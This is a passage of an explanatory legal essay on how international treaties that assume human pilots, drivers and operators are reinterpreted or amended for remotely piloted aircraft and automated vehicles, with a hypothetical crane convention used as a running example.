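# How international agreements premised on human operators adapt to autonomous systems

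## What treaties require of a human operator, and how treaties change

States wrote the main treaties on civil aviation, road traffic, shipping and armed conflict between the 1940s and the early 1980s, when people operated nearly every machine, and the treaties give duties to pilots, drivers, ships' masters and military commanders. An autonomous system performs a human operator's task for a period without anyone directing each step, as when a car drives itself or a cargo ship sails without a crew. Once such a system goes into service, governments have to work out whether the existing treaty wording allows it and, if not, how to change the wording among dozens of states that may want different things.

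Human-operator requirements are treaty rules that require a person to perform, supervise or answer for a task, or that assume a person will do so. The assumed requirements are easy to overlook. For example, Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions, one of the central treaties on the conduct of war, places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". No article requires the planner to be human, presumably because nobody in 1977 was considering any other kind of planner.

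### Presence, control, qualification and answerability

The most direct requirement is that a person be present. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 (the 1968 Road Convention) states that "Every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver," but it does not say where the driver has to be.

The same convention separately requires that every driver "at all times be able to control his vehicle". Because this requires only the ability to control the vehicle, a driver who has let go of the wheel may still comply, but one whose car does not respond to the steering wheel does not.

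Other provisions require operators to be qualified. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of modern civil aviation, pilots on international flights need "certificates of competency and licenses". One government examines the person in advance, and other governments rely on the result. Whole administrative systems depend on such rules. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, even vets how states train, examine and certify seafarers under a 1978 convention, according to IMO's *Conventions*, an overview of its treaty work. Software can also pass tests, but not the ones these treaties require.

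Answerability means that someone bears the consequences after a rule is broken. Nothing in the 1972 regulations for preventing collisions at sea frees "the owner, master or crew" from the consequences of neglecting the rules. An owner can be a company ashore, so a rule like this may still apply when a ship has no crew.

Automation makes some of these requirements harder to meet than others. If the driver works from a control room, it is doubtful that the driver counts as present, but the driver may still have control if the data link is good. If there is no driver, a licensing rule has no one to apply to. Answerability seems the least affected, since the law has long held companies liable for what their machines do. Company liability is less useful in war, where the issue is often one person's criminal guilt.

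### A convention on cranes

A hypothetical treaty makes it easier to compare the ways treaties change. In 1960, fifty states conclude a convention, with no end date, to protect dock workers from falling loads. Article 5 reads "every crane shall have an operator", and Article 6 requires operators to be at least eighteen. The convention does not define "operator". A technical annex describes the operator's cab, including its windows and brake lever. Some of the cranes are mobile and cross borders for work. Sixty years later, the ports want to move the operator into an office with camera screens, and then to let software run the cranes without an operator.

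| Route | Who must agree | Who ends up bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation in good faith | Nobody: each state reads the text for itself, and a court does so if a dispute reaches one | One state's reading binds no other state; a judgment binds the parties to the case |
| Subsequent agreement | All the parties, in any form | Every party faces the agreed reading, which interpreters must take into account |
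| Subsequent practice | All the parties, some of them perhaps by silence | The same as for a subsequent agreement |
| Amendment by ratification | Enough parties to adopt it; each then decides whether to ratify | Only the states that ratify, unless the treaty has another rule |
| Amendment by tacit acceptance | Enough parties to adopt it, with too few objectors to block it | Usually every party that did not object |
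| Change to a technical annex | Whoever the treaty names, often with tacit acceptance | Usually every party that did not object |
| New treaty | The states that choose to join | Those states only |
| Non-binding instrument | Whoever adopts it | Nobody |

### Changing the meaning and leaving the text alone

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), or Law of Treaties Convention, sets the rules for interpreting treaties. Article 31 requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith and give its words their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. These rules also apply beyond the convention's members. In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice applied them as customary law to an 1858 treaty and to Nicaragua, which had never joined the convention. The same rules therefore apply to the older transport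 treaties.

Read this way, Article 5 of the crane convention applies with little difficulty to the operator in the office. In ordinary speech an operator is someone who works a machine, the article does not specify where that person sits, and a person who can see the load and stop it serves the purpose of protecting dock workers. The best argument against including the office operator is that the annex, which is part of the context, describes a cab. Article 5 is harder to apply to software. "Operator" can also mean a firm, as in "port operator", and a lawyer might argue that a company running its cranes by computer satisfies the article. That argument conflicts with Article 6, because neither a company nor a program can be eighteen in the sense the drafters had in mind.

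The fifty governments might prefer to settle the matter among themselves. Under Article 31, interpreters must also consider later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning, and later practice that establishes such an agreement. The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of jurists, detailed how this works in a set of conclusions with commentary. The conclusions themselves are annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019).

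The formal requirements are light. The parties need a common understanding that they are aware of and accept, but it need not be legally binding. A decision at a conference of the parties can express it if they agree in substance. A one-page decision that "operator" includes a person controlling the crane from elsewhere would be enough if all fifty states actually agreed with that reading.

Practice takes longer to build. Suppose inspectors in thirty states approve cranes run from an office for a decade. Their conduct counts as practice under the treaty, as do court rulings and legislation, but the habits of crane manufacturers do not. Silence from the other twenty states may amount to acceptance, but only if the circumstances called for a reaction. If the parties merely agree to stop applying Article 5 during a trial period, they have not interpreted it, because they have taken no position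 on what it means.

Objections from a few states can prevent practice from establishing agreement on what a treaty means. The International Court of Justice's 2026 advisory opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* concerns a 1948 International Labour Organization (ILO) treaty on freedom of association. A significant majority of the treaty's parties accepted that it protects strikes, but a number of others had challenged that reading. The Court held that such conflicting positions rule out an agreement established by practice. It did not specify the minimum number of objectors, but on its reasoning a single clear objection might be enough. Practice that falls short of agreement still has a lesser role under Article 32 of the Law of Treaties Convention. It can confirm a meaning reached by other means or help interpret an ambiguous text.

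### Changing the text

Article 39 of the Law of Treaties Convention allows the parties to a treaty to amend it by agreement. Article 40 sets a default procedure for multilateral treaties that lack their own. Whoever proposes an amendment must notify all the contracting states, and each has the right to take part in deciding how to respond and in negotiating any amendment. The amendment binds only the states that join it.

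Suppose thirty-four of the fifty states in a crane convention ratify a new Article 5 that requires "an operator or an automated control system". The other sixteen keep the old article, which also continues to govern relations between the two groups. A crane that works without an operator in a ratifying state still needs one when it crosses into one of the sixteen. Unless it declares otherwise, a country that joins the convention later becomes a party to the new text, and to the old text in its dealings with the sixteen.

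Article 41 allows two or more parties to change a treaty between themselves alone, after notifying the other parties. The treaty must not prohibit the change, and the change must leave the other parties' rights and duties unaffected and be compatible with the purpose of the treaty as a whole. Two neighbours could perhaps use this for cranes that never leave their shared port. Drafters might also keep the wording of Article 5 and add a deeming clause, which treats the requirement as met under stated conditions.

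Many treaties depart from the default amendment rules, and the rules they use instead determine how long an amendment takes. IMO (1991) adopted an amendment to its founding convention that added one of its committees to the text. Under that convention, an amendment enters into force for all members, including those that never accepted it, one year after two thirds of them have accepted it. This administrative change took effect in December 2008, seventeen years after its adoption.

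Amendments to safety rules did worse under the same kind of threshold. Between 1966 and 1973 governments adopted a series of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, but according to IMO none received enough acceptances to take effect. The 1974 version therefore introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical annexes. An amendment counts as accepted after two years, or a shorter period of at least one year, unless more than a third of the governments object or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. IMO says amendments usually take 18 to 24 months to take effect. The IMO's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2004) took slightly longer, from 20 May 2004 to 1 July 2006.

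With fifty crane states, a two-thirds rule requires reformers to collect thirty-four acceptances. Under a one-third objection rule, the amendment passes unless opponents collect seventeen objections, so every government that does nothing helps it pass. The 1968 Road Convention also has a procedure that counts objections, with its own thresholds.

States tend to reserve amendments this fast for technical matters. In the crane convention, an annex amendment could replace the cab's windows with camera screens within a couple of years, which would remove the best objection to an operator working from an office. It could not sensibly abolish the operator, because Article 5, in the body of the treaty, requires one. The boundary between body and annex is partly accidental. SOLAS keeps nearly all its substantive rules in the annex, so a provision that would be hard to amend in one treaty may be fairly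 easy to amend in another, depending on where the original drafters put it.

States can avoid an old treaty's amendment clause by concluding a new treaty, as they did when the 1974 SOLAS treaty incorporated the stalled changes. But a new treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Under Article 59 of the Law of Treaties Convention, it ends the earlier treaty only if all the parties to the earlier one join it, and either intend the replacement or cannot apply both at once. If twenty of the fifty parties to a crane treaty conclude a new convention on automated cranes, the other thirty carry on under the old treaty. Adopting a text can also be difficult, especially in bodies that decide by consensus, as the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons do.

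A non-binding instrument, such as a resolution or a code of practice, is often the quickest to adopt. The crane conference could recommend safety standards for unattended cranes within a year, though these would create no obligations between states. The recommendation may still have legal effects, because an agreed interpretation can affect how a treaty is read without being binding. If all fifty states use the recommendation to record a shared view of what "operator" means, it can also be a subsequent agreement. If they recommend standards without addressing the definition, Article 5 is unchanged.

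A state that tires of waiting cannot withdraw from the convention just by declaring it obsolete. Article 62 allows withdrawal for a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state whose ports could still hire crane operators, but find them expensive, would have a poor case.

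### Where interpretation ends

It is unclear how far the fifty states could go without amending anything, because the line between interpretation and amendment is sometimes hard to draw in practice. The International Law Commission, borrowing a scholar's phrase, calls it "difficult, if not impossible, to fix". When all the parties agree on a reading, states and courts give them wide latitude, occasionally beyond the ordinary meaning of the words, and hesitate to call the result an amendment. In its conclusions, the Commission therefore presumes that parties who agree on a practice intend to interpret their treaty, not to change its terms.

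Lawyers have long disagreed about whether practice alone can openly amend a treaty. The Commission once proposed an article saying that it could, but the conference that negotiated the Law of Treaties Convention deleted it by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Many scholars believe the delegates only wanted to leave the matter open. The International Court of Justice has never expressly found that practice modified a treaty. The European Court of Human Rights has come much closer. It took the near-total abandonment of capital punishment in Europe as a strong sign that states had amended the exception allowing it in their human rights convention. The main worry about informal change is that it bypasses the amendment procedure the parties agreed. It can also cause constitutional problems within a state, because its parliament may have approved a rather different agreement.

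The Court set a firmer limit in *Navigational and Related Rights*. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica free navigation on a Nicaraguan river "for the purposes of commerce", and Costa Rica argued that commerce included nearly any dealings between people. The Court rejected that reading because it would have left the phrase with virtually no effect.

That reasoning rules out the boldest reading of Article 5. If "operator" covers whatever makes a crane move, including software, then every working crane has one and the article requires nothing. Whether a person in an office counts as the operator is a matter of interpretation. It is arguable that one person watching twelve cranes is enough, since Article 5 does not require a separate operator for each crane, and an agreed decision would help a great deal here. A crane that no person operates or supervises needs an amendment or a new treaty. If all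 fifty states agreed, they could perhaps call this change an interpretation anyway and meet no resistance, but they could hardly do so if even a few objected.

### The dispute over evolving meaning

Unanimity is hard to get, so it matters whether a word in a treaty can acquire a new meaning without it. Nicaragua argued that "comercio" meant trade in goods in 1858, and that only the original meaning was faithful to the drafters' intent. The Court held instead that when parties use a generic term in a treaty of very long or unlimited duration, they must be presumed to have intended its meaning to evolve. "Commerce" is a generic term and the treaty was perpetual, so Costa Rica's right extended to boats carrying paying tourists.

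Judge Skotnikov reached the same result for a different reason, as the International Law Commission recounts. Nicaragua had allowed tourist trips for at least a decade without protest, which in his view showed an agreement. His approach requires evidence that the state accepted the new meaning, while under the majority's approach the choice of word and the treaty's duration can be enough.

The practical case for letting a treaty's meaning evolve is strongest when the treaty has many members. A New Zealand appeal judge, quoted by the Commission, called revision of the 1980 child abduction convention "simply impracticable" with so many states involved, so the treaty had to be kept up to date through interpretation. The precedent that comes closest to dealing with machinery is the *Iron Rhine* arbitration between Belgium and the Netherlands, over the revival of an old railway line. It involved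 new technical developments in how the railway would run, not a generic term. The tribunal still accepted that even rather technical rules may need an evolving reading to keep the arrangement workable.

An older approach instead reads a treaty's words as its drafters understood them. *The Interpretation of Treaties over Time*, a book chapter, still treats original meaning as the main principle, with an exception for terms that make legal sense only if their meaning evolves. Courts have tended to give specific terms, such as the "main channel" of a river, their original meaning. Later practice can also help preserve the original meaning. The US Supreme Court declined to extend "bodily injury" in a 1929 air transport convention to purely mental harm, partly because most parties had never understood it that way. The Commission did not favor either approach in general.

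The deeper objection concerns consent, and the 2026 strike opinion shows why it persists. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had argued to the International Court of Justice that the convention did not explicitly mention strikes, which suggested that it did not cover them. The Court agreed that objections like Japan's prevented states from establishing an agreement through practice, but it still found that the convention protects the right to strike. It relied on the ordinary meaning of workers' "activities", the convention's purpose and two human rights covenants of 1966. It noted that none of the four states that objected in the proceedings had excluded the right to strike as such when joining the covenant that protects it.

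UN News (2026) reported that four judges dissented from the central conclusion. Judge Tomka thought the majority had stretched the convention beyond what states had agreed, and Judge Xue called the ruling "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation". The majority presented its reading as the convention's ordinary meaning and did not need to argue that the meaning of a term had evolved. But for a state that had rejected that reading for years, the effect is much the same as if the meaning had changed.

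"Operator" in a treaty without an end date is probably generic enough to cover new ways of operating a crane, but it is much less clear that it can cover a crane with no operator. Carrying tourists for money was still commerce, whereas a crane that nobody operates is hard to describe as having a new sort of operator. A port's lawyers would do better to start from *Iron Rhine*, where the tribunal cared about keeping the arrangement workable and did not need a term whose meaning could change. Even there, the new technology served a right of transit that Belgium already held, whereas interpreting Article 5 as not requiring an operator would take away a protection that the other states, and the dock workers under the load, had been promised.

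## Aviation from 1929 to 2026: from the pilot on board to the remote pilot

Governments wrote a rule for pilotless aircraft decades before civil operators had much use for them. The rule first appeared in an amendment to the Paris Convention, the International Commission of Air Navigation's *Convention Relating to the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1919), which originally had nothing on pilotless flight. On 15 June 1929 the commission approved a protocol that changed several articles. The new Article 15 barred any aircraft "capable of being flown without a pilot" from flying without one over another member's territory unless it had special authorization. The protocol took effect on 17 May 1933.

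The Chicago Convention of 1944 replaced the Paris Convention. *Legal perspectives on the cross-border operations of unmanned aircraft systems* (Fiallos Pazmino, 2019) reports that India's delegation proposed keeping the clause and that the drafters accepted it with one minor change. The clause became Article 8, which requires authorization and commits each state to ensuring that pilotless flights in regions open to civil aircraft are "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft".

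The drafters expected crewless flight because it had already happened. Both remotely controlled and uncontrolled aircraft existed by the First World War, according to the *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2015) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that the Chicago Convention set up. States also claimed exclusive sovereignty over their airspace and had an interest in what a neighbour's unmanned aircraft might do above their cities. The drafters of the road and sea treaties probably felt no such pressure, and they did not provide for driverless vehicles or ships without a master.

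Unlike the crane convention's rule that "every crane shall have an operator", Article 8 allows pilotless flight if the state below consents, which it can do without any amendment. The requirements for a human operator are in Article 32 and Annex 2. Article 32 requires the state that registered the aircraft to issue or validate its pilots' licences. Annex 2, which contains the rules of the air, makes the pilot-in-command responsible for the flight and gives that person the final say over it.

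### Whether a remote pilot is a pilot

An aircraft flown by a trained professional at a desk on the ground has a pilot in the ordinary sense of the word. Fiallos Pazmino sets out the argument that Article 8 would therefore cover only aircraft that fly with no pilot intervention at all, and remotely piloted aircraft would not need special authorization. They might even benefit from Article 5 of the convention, which gives non-scheduled flights a right to enter foreign airspace. The legal scholar Mikko Huttunen thought that would be something of a safety hazard with current technology.

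Governments, however, read Article 8 as covering remote-controlled aircraft as well as autonomous ones. In 1997 a member of the House of Lords asked what limits applied to people who flew remote-controlled aircraft in other countries' airspace, and the British transport minister replied that Article 8 governed the matter (Hansard, 1997). In 2003 an ICAO conference endorsed the same view as part of a global concept for managing air traffic, which ICAO published in 2005. Under that concept, an aircraft is pilotless if it has no pilot-in-command on board, whether someone controls it from another place or it is "programmed and fully autonomous". ICAO's Assembly, where all member states sit, endorsed this understanding in 2004.

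ICAO gave its reasons in Circular 328, a guidance document of March 2011 that it later reprinted in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2021), a paper for a regional meeting. ICAO argued that "flown without a pilot" must mean without a pilot on board, because remote-controlled aircraft already existed when states drafted the clause. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because the drafters' knowledge of such aircraft shows only that they could have meant to include them, and ICAO cites no drafter who said so. The Assembly's endorsement is stronger support for this reading, because it may amount to a subsequent agreement on what Article 8 means, and ICAO has based its later rules on it.

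Interpreting "pilot" as someone on board preserved each state's veto over foreign drones, but it also took the people flying them out of the treaty's licensing system. Under this interpretation, Article 32 does not require remote pilots to have a licence. ICAO accepted this in the circular, but added that they must hold a licence or certificate anyway, for the safety of the system. In ICAO's *Study of Legal Issues Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2015), lawyers in its secretariat concluded that Article 33, which obliges states to recognize each other's licences, does not cover remote pilots either.

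Liability caused less trouble. The Montreal Convention of 1999, the main treaty on airlines' liability for passengers and cargo, applies to carriage "performed by aircraft". ICAO's lawyers found that a remotely piloted aircraft is unquestionably an aircraft, so the treaty still applies to a carrier whose pilot is on the ground.

### Standards adopted by the Council

ICAO used the annexes, which are much easier to change, rather than ask its members to amend Article 32. The Council, a smaller body that the Assembly elects, adopts an annex or an amendment by a two-thirds vote. The text then takes effect by tacit acceptance, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval within a set period. The Council sets a later date for the text to apply, which gives governments and industry time to prepare.

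The annexes bind states less strictly than the articles of the convention do. In the wording that Fiallos Pazmino quotes, states will "endeavour" to follow the annexes' recommended practices and "will conform" to their standards. But a state that cannot comply with a standard may depart from it if it notifies ICAO of the difference. States do not have this freedom over the high seas, because Article 12 of the convention makes ICAO's rules of the air binding there.

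ICAO was slow to conclude that it needed new standards for unmanned aircraft. It began consulting states in 2005, and participants at an informal meeting in Florida in January 2007 still saw no specific need for them. A study group formed that April. In March 2012 the ICAO Council adopted the first substantial package of standards, in Annex 2 and in Annex 7 on registration marks. UAS Vision, a trade news site, reported that the standards would apply from 15 November 2012 and that anyone flying an unmanned aircraft internationally would need a certified system, a licensed pilot and a certified operator. An operator must also request permission from each state on the route, normally at least seven days before the flight.

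ICAO now required states to license remote pilots in line with Annex 1, on personnel licensing, but Annex 1 had no standards for remote pilot licences. The Council added them later, and ICAO followed with training procedures in its *Approval of Amendment 6 to the PANS-TRG* (2018). The licensing standards became applicable only in November 2022, ten years after ICAO began requiring the licences.

The remaining rules followed more steadily. In 2021 the Council adopted airworthiness standards in Annex 8 for remotely piloted aeroplanes and helicopters and, as Freight News reported, for the stations from which people fly them. That year it also added rules to Annex 10 on the radio link between pilot and aircraft. A document submitted to a conference of the ITU, the UN agency for radio frequencies, describes security requirements for that link, including authentication, so that the aircraft can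 distinguish its own pilot's commands from anyone else's.

These annexes transfer most of a cockpit pilot's duties to the remote pilot, following the principle in ICAO's circular that both have the same ultimate responsibility for their aircraft's safety. Both must know air law, navigation and weather, and pass a skill test. ICAO allowed that the medical requirements might differ. A remote pilot must monitor the aircraft throughout the flight, answer air traffic control, and land if a state orders it. Avoiding collisions is harder for someone who cannot look out of the window, so the aircraft needs equipment to detect other traffic.

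Flying from a distance also creates duties that cockpit pilots never had. On an ocean crossing, a pilot in North America might hand control to another in Asia. Both need to know exactly when responsibility passes, and they may be in countries with different licensing authorities. ICAO suggested in the manual that the state where the pilot's station is might be better placed to oversee the licence than the state that registered the aircraft.

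The definition of a remote pilot has loosened. In 2011, it was the person who "manipulates the flight controls". In the 2015 manual, it was a person to whom the operator has assigned essential duties and who manipulates the controls "as appropriate". Someone who supervises a largely automatic flight seems to fit the newer wording.

### What changed in November 2026

The operating standards, Part IV of Annex 6, came last. The Council adopted them on 18 March 2024, and they took effect on 22 July 2024, according to standart.aero's *Operation of Aircraft. Part IV. International Operations*, a catalogue entry for the text. They set out what an operator must show to be certified for international flights with remotely piloted aircraft. About fifteen ICAO panels and other expert groups took part, across eight rounds of coordination, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex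 6 Part IV*. The standards cover controlled airspace and controlled aerodromes, where air traffic controllers direct the traffic.

Part IV was due to become applicable on 26 November 2026. *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, in ICAO's magazine Uniting Aviation, gives that date. Applicability needs no further vote, so unless the Council postponed the date, the standards have applied since then. The announcements all came before that date, though, so they show only what was scheduled. The airworthiness standards had the same date, and the link standards were due by that month.

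A state whose companies want to fly these aircraft abroad must now be able to assess and certify them, then supervise them afterwards. It must also align its regulations with Part IV or notify ICAO where they differ. Some governments started early. Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026), the official list of Australia's departures from ICAO's rules, already covered Part IV in its 14 May edition.

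Article 8 of the Chicago Convention still applies to remotely piloted aircraft, so even a certified operator with a licensed pilot must obtain special authorization from every state it overflies, and any state may refuse. States may agree on simpler procedures among themselves. In 2011, ICAO hoped that a full set of standards would eventually make such flights about as easy to arrange as flights with a pilot on board.

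ICAO's rules for remotely piloted aircraft are not yet complete. ICAO described the "basic building blocks" as in place when it announced the adoption of Part IV, but a later statement reported by Unmanned Airspace listed several unfinished items, including collision avoidance, procedures for the radio link, the use of aerodromes and interception by military aircraft. Cross-border traffic was also light in 2016, the date of the latest detailed ICAO survey that Fiallos Pazmino could report. Of the 61 states that answered, 26 had received a foreign operator's request for special authorization in the previous two years. They approved about 80 percent of the requests.

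### When the link fails

In an ordinary aircraft, cables or a data line connect the pilot to the control surfaces, and a break can bring the aircraft down. A remote pilot depends on a radio link, often via satellite. ICAO expected these links to fail occasionally even with a backup, so it wanted designers to ensure that a failure would not lead to a collision or an uncontrolled crash.

Most interruptions to the link between the remote pilot and the aircraft are too short to matter. For each design, the manufacturer and the certifying authority agree on the longest tolerable delay, which depends on the phase of flight and on how much the aircraft can do by itself. If a delay exceeds that limit, the link counts as lost. The aircraft can then alert controllers with a special transponder code, and it begins a procedure that people programmed in advance.

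ICAO considered five procedures for an aircraft that loses its command link. The aircraft could continue to its destination, but it might fly without command for hours or even days, cross several borders, and land in weather that was not forecast at departure. Returning to the starting point has much the same drawbacks. Climbing to regain the signal could take the aircraft through other traffic, and ending the flight at once endangers people below. For most operations, ICAO preferred landing at the nearest suitable site that had agreed to receive aircraft without a link.

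During the flight, the remote pilot updates the choice of landing site as the weather changes. If the link to the aircraft fails, the pilot tells controllers which procedure the aircraft will follow. The pilot cannot intervene while the link is down, and ICAO acknowledged that the aircraft is then "not under the command" of the remote pilot. If the link returns, the pilot must coordinate with air traffic control before changing the aircraft's path.

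ICAO therefore accepts, for a limited time, a flight that no person can control. Human judgement still plays a part through the pilot's choice of landing site and the procedure that people programmed in advance, but neither helps much if something happens that those people did not foresee. Shipping regulators face a similar problem when a ship's master is ashore.

### Why ICAO left out autonomous aircraft

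ICAO defines an autonomous aircraft as one that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". A remotely piloted aircraft that has lost its control link comes close to that description, but only because something has failed. ICAO excluded only aircraft that nobody could take over even when everything worked.

The study group made that choice in September 2009, when it decided that only remotely piloted aircraft could share airspace and aerodromes with conventional ones. In the circular, ICAO explained that the pilot's functions were essential for the aircraft to behave safely and predictably around other traffic and air traffic control. It added that, for the foreseeable future, "under no circumstances will the pilot responsibility be replaced by technologies". The 2015 manual excluded both autonomous aircraft and operations in which one station manages several aircraft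 at once.

ICAO also tried to derive the exclusion from the treaty. It argued that a remote pilot is essential near other civil aircraft because Article 8 requires pilotless aircraft to be "so controlled" as to avoid danger. This argument is much weaker than the 2011 argument from safety. Article 8 does not specify who or what must do the controlling, and ICAO itself reads it as covering fully autonomous aircraft, which a state can authorize. The circular even allows that states might accommodate such aircraft under special provisions or in airspace set aside for them. The safety argument had better support in 2011 because, by ICAO's account, the technology to help even a remote pilot avoid collisions was not ready.

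The standards allow the pilot to work remotely, but they still require a licensed person who answers for each flight and can normally intervene. The Chicago Convention itself provides less support for this requirement. It allowed for flight without a pilot from the start, and ICAO interpreted its article on licensing as excluding remote pilots. The Council then restored the licensing requirement in annexes, from which states can depart by giving notice.

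The law therefore protects a human role less in remote flight than in a cockpit, and that protection is easier to change. The Council could adopt standards for autonomous aircraft by the same two-thirds vote, although states would probably have to revisit how the rules of the air, which address a pilot-in-command, apply to an aircraft without one. States have not yet settled even how the convention applies to aircraft with no pilot on board. In late October 2026, ICAO's Legal Committee confirmed that ICAO needed to keep working on that question, partly to avoid a patchwork of national rules, according to ATC News' *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026). For now, anyone who wants to send an autonomous freighter abroad must ask each state along the route for permission, as the 1929 protocol required.

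## Road traffic from 2011 to 2022: two amendments to the driver requirement

Both of the main conventions on road traffic require every vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it. Neither has a clause like the one on pilotless aircraft in the Chicago Convention, and neither originally made an exception for self-driving cars. The parties to the 1968 Road Convention have amended it twice to deal with such cars, with effect from 2016 and 2022. The 1949 Convention on Road Traffic (the 1949 Road Convention) has almost the same requirement, and nobody has managed to change it.

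### One requirement in two conventions

Article 8 of the 1949 Road Convention reads "Every vehicle or combination of vehicles proceeding as a unit shall have a driver". Drivers must "at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals". The 1968 Road Convention repeats both rules in its own Article 8, with minor wording changes. Under Article 13, every driver must also "in all circumstances have his vehicle under control" and be "at all times in a position to perform all manoeuvres required of him".

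The drafters of the 1968 convention clearly had a human driver in mind. The consolidated text attached to the Sultanate of Oman's *مرسوم سلطاني رقم ٢٠ / ٢٠٢٠* (2020), the decree approving its accession, defines a driver as "any person who drives a motor vehicle or other vehicle", whereas the owner of a foreign vehicle may be a "natural or legal person". A lawyer could argue from this difference in wording that a company cannot be a driver. The rule that drivers must be physically and mentally fit is better evidence because, like the age limit in the crane convention, it makes no sense for a company or a program.

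Which convention applies depends on the countries involved. In *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith counted 133 states bound by at least one of them: 52 by the 1949 convention alone, 34 by the 1968 convention alone and 47 by both. The United States ratified the 1949 convention in 1950 (Stanford CIS, 2012) but has never joined the 1968 convention.

States that are party to both conventions disagree about whether they still have obligations under the 1949 one. Article 48 of the 1968 convention replaces the 1949 convention "in relations between the Contracting Parties". Some governments conclude that a state party to both is no longer bound by the older text. Others reply, more convincingly, that France and Italy cannot release each other from what both promised the United States under the 1949 convention. The disagreement matters because the 1949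 convention is harder to amend, which is partly why governments wrote the 1968 one.

### Hands, attention or the power to intervene

The strictest reading of "control" requires the driver to be steering. Carmakers felt constrained by a reading close to this. In May 2014, the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management quoted Daimler's head of research as saying he could take his hands off the wheel only "to a limited extent". The treaty wording gives the strictest reading little support, because both conventions require only that the driver be able to control the vehicle.

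It is easier to argue that control requires attention. Article 13 links control to "due and proper care", and since 2006 Article 8(6) has required drivers to minimize any activity other than driving. A sleeping driver has the brake pedal within reach but is hardly in a position to perform every manoeuvre the traffic requires.

The most permissive of the three readings requires only the power to intervene. Smith applied it to the 1949 text in *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal*, a 2014 article on US law. Smith reasoned that the law permits whatever it does not prohibit, so a human who can intervene in the car's operation probably satisfies Article 8. Smith (2013), in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, had answered newspaper reports that driverless cars were illegal in all fifty states by arguing that novelty alone does not make an invention illegal.

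The reference to animals slightly supports this reading, because a horse can see a ditch for itself and the drafters required its driver only to guide it. But they used a different verb for vehicles. A harder problem is that the power to intervene may be of little use to a person who has stopped watching. *Easing the Brakes on Autonomous Driving* (Böning and Canny, 2021) cites a carmakers' study that found four seconds enough for a driver to take over, but also a simulator study suggesting that drivers need longer to regain their awareness of the traffic.

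By 2020 the debate had moved from the requirement for control to the requirement for a driver. Smith found three positions among governments. Some held that only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver, so at least some automated cars have none. Others counted anyone with strategic control as a driver, such as a person who sets the destination or can tell the car to stop. A third group thought the requirement did not apply to automated driving because its drafters had never considered automation.

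The second position is too broad, because it would also make a taxi passenger, who names the destination and can ask to stop, the driver. The third is hard to reconcile with the word "every". Both still had support, which Smith thought more likely in common-law countries that had ratified the 1949 convention without copying its provisions into national law. Civil-law countries that had ratified the 1968 convention and written its rules into their own traffic codes tended towards the first. For them, any doubt about the treaty's wording also affected a statute that police and courts apply.

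### A conflict between two sets of UN rules

The first amendment arose from a dispute about driver assistance rather than driverless cars. At the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1) is responsible for the road traffic conventions, and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) writes technical rules for vehicles. New assistance systems met the technical rules but were hard to reconcile with the requirement that a driver always be able to control the vehicle.

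WP.1 had a paper from 2011 on making the two sets of rules consistent, and a 2012 paper on how to define an "advanced driver assistance system". By June 2013 several drafts were in circulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. Germany had submitted one text, and Belgium, France, Italy, Sweden and the United States had submitted another containing the results of an informal expert group. OICA, the carmakers' international association, offered a third that agreed in principle with Germany's, and WP.29 invited Germany and OICA to combine their texts. The United States took part although it was not a party to the convention under discussion, presumably because any agreed meaning of "control" would affect how others read the same wording in the 1949 text.

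WP.1 still had no consensus at the start of March 2014 on what the amendment should be, or whether there should be one, Pesut reported for the UNECE secretariat in *Regulatory challenges for the introduction of automated driving* (2014). Some delegations wanted no change, while others wanted a reference to the technical rules or a new definition of assistance systems. A compromise was taking shape around the last two ideas. WP.1 adopted an amendment on 26 March, according to the United Nations' notice to the parties, *Proposition d'amendements aux articles 8 et 39 de la Convention* (2014). Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy had proposed it.

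Carmakers were open about their interest in changing the law. In August 2013, a Mercedes-Benz car drove 103 kilometres from Mannheim to Pforzheim without any driver input, and a Daimler spokeswoman told reporters that the legal framework now needed "to follow suit".

### What the first amendment changed

The new paragraph, Article 8(5bis), applies to "Vehicle systems which influence the way vehicles are driven", a phrase broad enough to cover anything from stability control to a system that steers along a motorway. Such a system "shall be deemed to be in conformity with" Article 8(5) and Article 13(1), the two provisions on control, if it meets either of two conditions. *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2016), published in the Dutch government's treaty series, Tractatenblad, contains the official English text.

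One way to qualify is to comply with international rules on how vehicle systems are built, fitted and used, which a footnote identifies as the UN regulations under two agreements, of 1958 and 1998. A system that qualifies this way does not have to let the driver override it, so an emergency brake that the driver cannot cancel can be lawful, even though the driver momentarily does not control the car.

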